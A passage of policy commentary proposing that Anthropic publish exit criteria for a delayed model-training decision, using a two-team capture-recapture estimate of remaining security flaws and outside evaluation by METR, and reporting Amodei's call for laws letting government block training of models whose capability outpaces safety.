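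Anthropic could publish exit criteria for the January decision without helping hackers. The 18,000 repairs are a poor measure, because they don't show how many flaws remain. One way to estimate this is to have two teams search the same systems independently. If one finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, the total is roughly:

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose the teams find 900 and 800 flaws, with 720 in common. The estimated total is 1,000, and together they have found 980, so about 20 remain. If the teams found the same numbers but had only 400 in common, the estimated total would be 1,800 and about 500 would remain. Anthropic could promise not to start training until the estimated number of remaining flaws fell below a stated threshold, and let an outside evaluator check the count. The two searches would have to differ substantially, because two copies of Claude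 would tend to find and miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

Alignment can't be counted as simply, but the company could at least name the evaluations it will use and let METR, which already assesses its models and safety practices, judge the results. Amodei's proposed law would go further. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that he wants the government to be able to block the training of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. His essay gives no figures for those levels and leaves a qualified agency to set them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.
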